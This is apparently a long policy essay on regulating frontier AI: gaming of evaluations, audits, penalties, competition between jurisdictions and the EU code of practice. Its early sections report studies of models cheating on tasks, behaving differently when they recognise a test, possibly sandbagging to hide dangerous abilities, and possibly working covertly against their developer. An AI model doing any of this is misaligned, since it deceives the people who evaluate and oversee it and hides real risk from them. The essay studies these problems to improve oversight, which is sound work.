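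An outside test in November 2026 suggests that models from the same developer can differ greatly in how they respond to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports giving Anthropic's models a task that was easy to cheat on. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that peralice hadn't designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it raises the possibility that Fable 5.2's low rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker is partly due to the model recognizing tests.

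Awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures:

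| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model mentioned being tested | 57.0 to 83.7% | 4.6 to 23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | |

The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured raised their scores a lot if the description was right and lowered them a lot if it was wrong. The researchers caution that they studied only six models and could match tests to real situations only approximately.

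A regulator can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that this awareness can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

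A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a possibility and says models may recognize tests more often than researchers think. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers' safety frameworks rely on test results. A falsely low score for knowledge of biological weapons could therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

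### Secret and changing tests

Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But experts have to keep writing new ones, and developers can't check a secret test for mistakes. If every question changes from one year to the next, a lower score may mean only that the new test was harder. A regulator could reuse some secret questions each year for comparison and replace them only when they leak.

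Test questions can leak to the developer as soon as a tester uses them. Singh and colleagues note that a developer running its model on its own servers receives every question that Arena users send to the model. The regulator could run the model on government computers instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the model itself, its most valuable property.

Keeping test questions secret helps stop developers from training for them, but a model could still recognize that a new question looks like a test. The regulator would therefore also have to make its scenarios more realistic for every generation of models.

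### Random audits

The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions from cars in ordinary use. An AI regulator could similarly open accounts under ordinary names, send random requests to a released model, and compare the answers with the official test results. This would be fairly cheap and could reveal that a developer had submitted a special version for testing.

A regulator that tests a model by sending it requests would be much less likely to find rare failures than common ones. If it sends 3,000 requests and sees no failures, it can be 95 percent confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. A model that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day.

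An auditor has to see a developer's internal records to find out whether it picked the best of many versions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the groups, is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. The team can examine training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models.

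Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi considers this arrangement useful but less than OpenAI promised in September. Even evaluators with full access might miss a model's awareness of being tested if the model never puts it into words.

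### Evidence from real use

A test that uses real situations is harder for a model to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them before its release. But a model may still recognize the test if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

Developers can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in real use, though outsiders can't easily check this claim.

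Privacy is the main drawback. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share users' conversations with outside researchers, so often only the company that built the model can see the most informative evidence. A regulator could send staff to examine the data at the company, but the developer of an open model may have little to show them, because other people run the model on their own computers.

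Incident data also can't reveal a danger that hasn't caused an incident yet. A developer that keeps poor records may look safer than a careful one, just as a water company can look better by reporting fewer of its spills.

### Penalties for false reports

Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. A large penalty can deter a developer from submitting a special version or hiding bad results, if the developer thinks it might get caught. But the penalty has no effect on a developer that honestly reports a score its model got by recognizing the test, because the report isn't false.

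The regulator could require developers to disclose every version they tested and how often each one mentioned being tested. But heavy penalties might lead a company to run fewer tests or keep fewer records, so that it has less to disclose. A developer could also reduce these mentions without making the model less aware that it is being tested. In one test in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of cases between an early stage of o3's training and its release, while misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

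A developer can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it didn't violate the treaty. The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and frequently reviewing whether the rule still works.

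### Broad bands instead of exact ranks

A regulator can reduce the reward for small, misleading gains by grouping developers into broad bands. On Chatbot Arena, identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart, a difference of four places in the ranking. With bands 100 points wide, a 17-point gain would have moved a model into a higher band only about 17 percent of the time.

Bands reduce the competition the regulator wants. A developer in the middle of the top band gets no credit for improving, while one just below a boundary has a strong reason to gain a few points by any means. Bands also do not correct large distortions. They would have put Volkswagen's diesels among the cars that met the limit, because the laboratory results did not show how much the cars emitted on the road.

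## A national regulator among competing jurisdictions

A regulator with good tests still has authority in only one country, while frontier developers raise money, train models and find customers in many. A strict scheme might lead them to work elsewhere. Governments that want to attract developers could then compete by loosening their rules, in a race to the bottom. But developers might also accept strict rules to reach a country's customers, and then follow the same rules everywhere.

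### The dispute over Delaware

American lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether competition between states improves or harms company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business, and that state's law determines its shareholders' rights. Most large companies choose Delaware, which earns substantial revenue from their fees and taxes.

In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the federal agency that regulates stock markets, argued that revenue from incorporations had led Delaware to favor managers over shareholders, because managers have the most influence over where a company incorporates. Other states then had a reason to offer similar terms. Cary proposed federal standards to stop this race to the bottom.

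Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. These companies would find it harder to raise money, and a rival could buy them cheaply and replace their managers. Managers would therefore have a reason to choose a state with laws that investors liked.

The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would expect. In 2004, Guhan Subramanian found this advantage only among small companies, and only until 1996. States may also compete less than both sides assumed, since most companies that don't incorporate in Delaware incorporate in their home state. In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Roe argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over important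 issues or threatens to.

Winter's argument is weaker for AI safety than for company law. Shareholders can protect themselves from bad company law by paying less for the shares, but the victims of an AI accident may have no dealings with the developer. Investors might even prefer a country with weak safety rules if outsiders would bear most of the harm.

### When strict rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread through trade. Congress let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars there. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and let California go further. Vogel also found that German carmakers, which already met American limits on the cars they exported, supported stricter limits in Europe. Companies that have already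 paid to comply abroad can gain when their rivals at home have to do the same.

Rules on how goods are produced may work differently from rules on what can be sold, because moving a factory is easier than giving up a large market. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that environmental rules had done much damage to American competitiveness. But Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to another county rather than disappeared, and moving between counties is much easier than moving abroad.

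Frontier AI has features of both Delaware companies and California cars.

| | Company law | Car emissions | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law applies | The state where the company incorporates | The state where people buy the car | The country of sale for most product rules, the country of training for rules on development |
| Who suffers from weak rules | Shareholders | People who breathe the air nearby | People in any country |
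| What it costs to escape strict rules | Some paperwork and a shareholder vote | The market | The market, unless people can download the model |
| Whether companies can offer two versions | Not relevant | Yes, at a cost | Easily for filters, much less easily for training and security |

### How a strict scheme could push development abroad

In the earlier example of two developers, a fine of 4 on haste made both of them careful. Suppose a developer can move abroad at a cost of 2, escape the fine and keep all its customers. If its rival stays and is careful, the developer earns 4 by doing the same, but 5 (7 minus 2) by leaving and being hasty. If its rival has left and is hasty, the developer earns 2 by staying and being careful, but 3 by leaving and being hasty. Both therefore leave, and each earns 3 instead of 4. The country has lost two developers without becoming any safer.

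This happens whenever moving costs less than 3. The country can prevent it by charging the fine on any hasty model sold there, wherever its developer works. A developer that moved would then earn only 1 (7 minus 2 minus 4) against a careful rival.

But a country can't enforce some rules by blocking sales. Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next one applies to work inside the company. If a foreign developer uses a powerful model only for its own research, it sells nothing that another country could block. A catastrophe that began there could still harm people everywhere. A strict country could therefore slow its own developers and remain exposed to most of the danger.

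Developers worry about being the only ones to slow down. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a possible pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. No national regulator can guarantee these conditions. OpenAI paused some work on its own that September, but complained that this hurt its competitive position.

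Developers can also respond to strict rules by withholding products instead of relocating. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing Llama models in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about privacy, but a developer could respond to a safety rule the same way. Europeans would then lose access to the model, and its developer would have no European sales to protect.

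### How market access could carry the rules abroad

A country has more influence over AI developers if they don't want to lose its customers. Italy is a much smaller market than the whole EU, but after its privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023, OpenAI added privacy information and controls and restored the service about a month later.

A country's influence over foreign developers depends on how much safety reduces their earnings. In the example, a foreign developer with a careful rival earns 4 by being careful everywhere and 7 by being hasty everywhere. It would leave a country that provided less than 43 percent of its earnings, because it could earn more than 4 by being hasty everywhere else. No single country is likely to provide that much. But if care reduced earnings by only 5 percent, a country that provided 6 percent would be worth staying in.

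The developer could also sell a safer version of its model in the strict country than elsewhere. This would be fairly easy if the versions differed only in a filter on users' requests. It would be harder if the rule covered how the developer trained the model or protected it from theft, because a thief could use the model anywhere. Rules on training and security are therefore more likely than rules on filters to protect people abroad.

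A government can add to this influence by refusing to buy from a developer with a poor rating. But a government may also want less safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

A published rating can also influence decisions in countries where the regulator has no legal power. A bank in Brazil could use a British regulator's rating to choose a supplier, and an engineer in India could use it to choose an employer. The private scorecards have had only a modest effect through reputation, but an official rating might have more influence abroad if the regulator had better access to the models.

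### Who signed Europe's code

The EU is the best current test of whether market access works as leverage. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are based. The Act sets out the duties of frontier developers in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

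Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, and xAI had signed one chapter (European Commission, 2025).

| What the company signed | Leading developers | How they can show that they comply with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | By following the code |
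| The safety chapter only | xAI | By following that chapter, and by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Nothing | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai | By other means, for any model the Act covers |

The European Commission (2025) promises signatories more predictability and less paperwork, and says it will focus on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Like South Korea's purchasing preference, these benefits give the safest company nothing extra. By not signing, Meta gives up these benefits, but it must still comply with the law.

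The code also goes further than some American laws by requiring outside evaluation of the most advanced models, though developers are exempt if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if they can't find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports that lawmakers removed a similar requirement from both California's and New York's frontier AI laws before passing them. An American developer that hires an outside evaluator to satisfy Europe may therefore offer a safer model at home too.

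CSIS thinks the similar AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly developed together, so their similarity doesn't prove that Europe exported its rules. The Biden administration set out an influential threshold for frontier models in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its own rules. Some experts worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a California safety bill before he helped lead work on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and a report for California's governor. American developers might have adopted many of the same practices without Europe's rules.

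### What Mistral and the Chinese developers can't prove

Mistral's last place in the July 2026 AI Safety Index doesn't show that European regulation failed. The AI Act also covers the models of Anthropic, which came first, so the ranking doesn't compare a regulated developer with an unregulated one. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index in June, two months before the European Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral also lost points by not answering the survey, and reviewers gave little credit for signing commitments.

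Signing a code isn't enough to earn a good safety grade. Mistral, for example, signed the whole code but had published no safety framework when reviewers graded it.

The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This suggests a domestic minimum standard can improve a developer's practices even if the developer ignores foreign rankings. But Z.ai's score was nearly twice DeepSeek's under the same national law, so company decisions matter too.

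A rule can also improve a company's practices at home without protecting people abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers isn't providing such a service.

### Washington and the states

American states can adopt their own schemes only as far as the federal government allows. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws. Congress had earlier considered and dropped a ten-year ban on such laws.

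Roe's argument about Delaware seems to fit AI, since the federal government may constrain an ambitious state more than other states do. But Cary wanted federal law to set minimum standards for states, while the White House wants it to stop them from regulating AI too strictly.

The states borrowed from one another and dropped their most controversial provisions, according to CSIS, so they haven't simply undercut one another. New York removed a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, and no state adopted California's earlier proposal for a shutdown switch. New York and Massachusetts moved towards the lighter law that California passed in 2025. CSIS attributes much of this to opposition from industry and the influence of California's example. But Illinois went further and required outside audits, and California passed its own laws on verifiers the following September.

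In June 2026, two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft federal law that included much of what the states had already required. It would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would set a minimum standard for the least active states, but it could stop stricter ones from testing a rating or reward before the whole country adopted it.

### Models that anyone can download

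A country can block a company's website or fine the company for selling a dangerous model, but neither the country nor the developer can recall copies of an open model. Users can run those copies in another country and share versions without the safeguards.

The regulator therefore has to act before release. It could make a developer test an open model as a condition of selling any of its products in the country. This might work with a company such as Meta, which has a large advertising business to protect, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its models away and has no sales in the country.

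After release, the regulator can still control some of the companies that use the model. It could require cloud providers to check that a model has adequate safeguards before they offer it, and hold app makers to the same standard. This would protect ordinary customers, but a criminal with enough hardware could run the original model privately.

### Regulating only one of two companies

A country that can't control foreign developers may choose to regulate only the local companies that adapt those developers' models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that this can make the final product less safe.

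In their model, a general-purpose developer first raises an AI model's safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the AI model for hospitals, can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. The two companies share revenue equal to the final safety level. The table applies these formulas to several rules, assuming that the companies split revenue equally.

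| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer spends money on safety because this raises the value of the final product. If a rule requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.38, the developer can spend nothing and let the specialist pay for all of it. The final product is then about a quarter less safe than without the rule. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, and one slightly above 0.50 would improve safety.

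In a milder example from Laufer and colleagues, the companies also bargain over revenue, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that in this simple version of the model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum imposed only on the specialist will lower safety. In a more complex illustration with three specialists, regulating only the developer improves safety slightly.

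In the last row, the rule makes the product twice as safe, and both companies earn more than they would without it. They couldn't rely on an informal agreement instead, because the specialist works last and would profit by doing less than it promised. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules even when they aren't trying to exclude rivals.

The model leaves out national borders and assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but they may not when the danger is to other people. A small country's rule would have little effect on a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere. The risk of backfiring would be greater if a large market, or many small ones, adopted weak rules for specialists alone. A country could reduce this risk by letting specialists use only general-purpose models that met a separate minimum safety standard, including those from foreign developers.

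### Shared tests, mutual recognition and market access

Several regulators could agree to use the same tests but set their own passing scores. A developer would save money by taking each test once, and buyers could compare models from different countries. Testers would also notice if a company gave one country a special version of its model. But a developer that learned to game the shared tests would get misleading scores everywhere, so regulators would still need some tests of their own. They would also have to trust one another with secret questions, which would be difficult for tests on weapons or hacking.

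Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the others' ratings as its own. The EU applies a similar principle to many ordinary products, which companies can generally sell throughout the EU once they can lawfully sell them in one member country. Mutual recognition would save developers even more work, but it would recreate the conditions Cary described in Delaware. A developer could go to the most lenient regulator and use its rating everywhere, much as banks chose the most generous credit rating agency. Countries that wanted developers' fees or investment would have a reason to be lenient.

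Countries could limit this danger by recognizing each other's test results instead of overall ratings. A European regulator might accept an American test for biological weapons but decide for itself whether the result was good enough. Each country would also have to let the others repeat some of its tests, and would lose recognition if its results were consistently too favorable.

Differences between laws would also limit recognition. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American state laws on frontier AI leave out. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while the main state laws start at 10²⁶. CSIS cites a May 2026 count of about fifteen models between these thresholds and three above the higher one. Most of the models the EU covers might therefore have no American rating for it to recognize.

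Of these remedies, only conditions on market access can force an unwilling foreign developer to take part, but they can also provoke its government. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign its voluntary code. The United States can also restrict access, as it did in June when it barred non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Such restrictions prevent a foreign regulator from rating a model because its staff aren't allowed to use it.

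Smaller countries would have more influence over developers if they set the same conditions. Suppose meeting a safety minimum costs a developer 5 percent of its earnings, and five countries each provide 2 percent. The developer would rather leave any one of them than change its models. If all five required the same minimum, it would lose 10 percent by leaving and only 5 percent by complying. The five countries would first have to agree on the minimum, and each would have to refuse the developer an exemption even if it offered to build a data center there in return.
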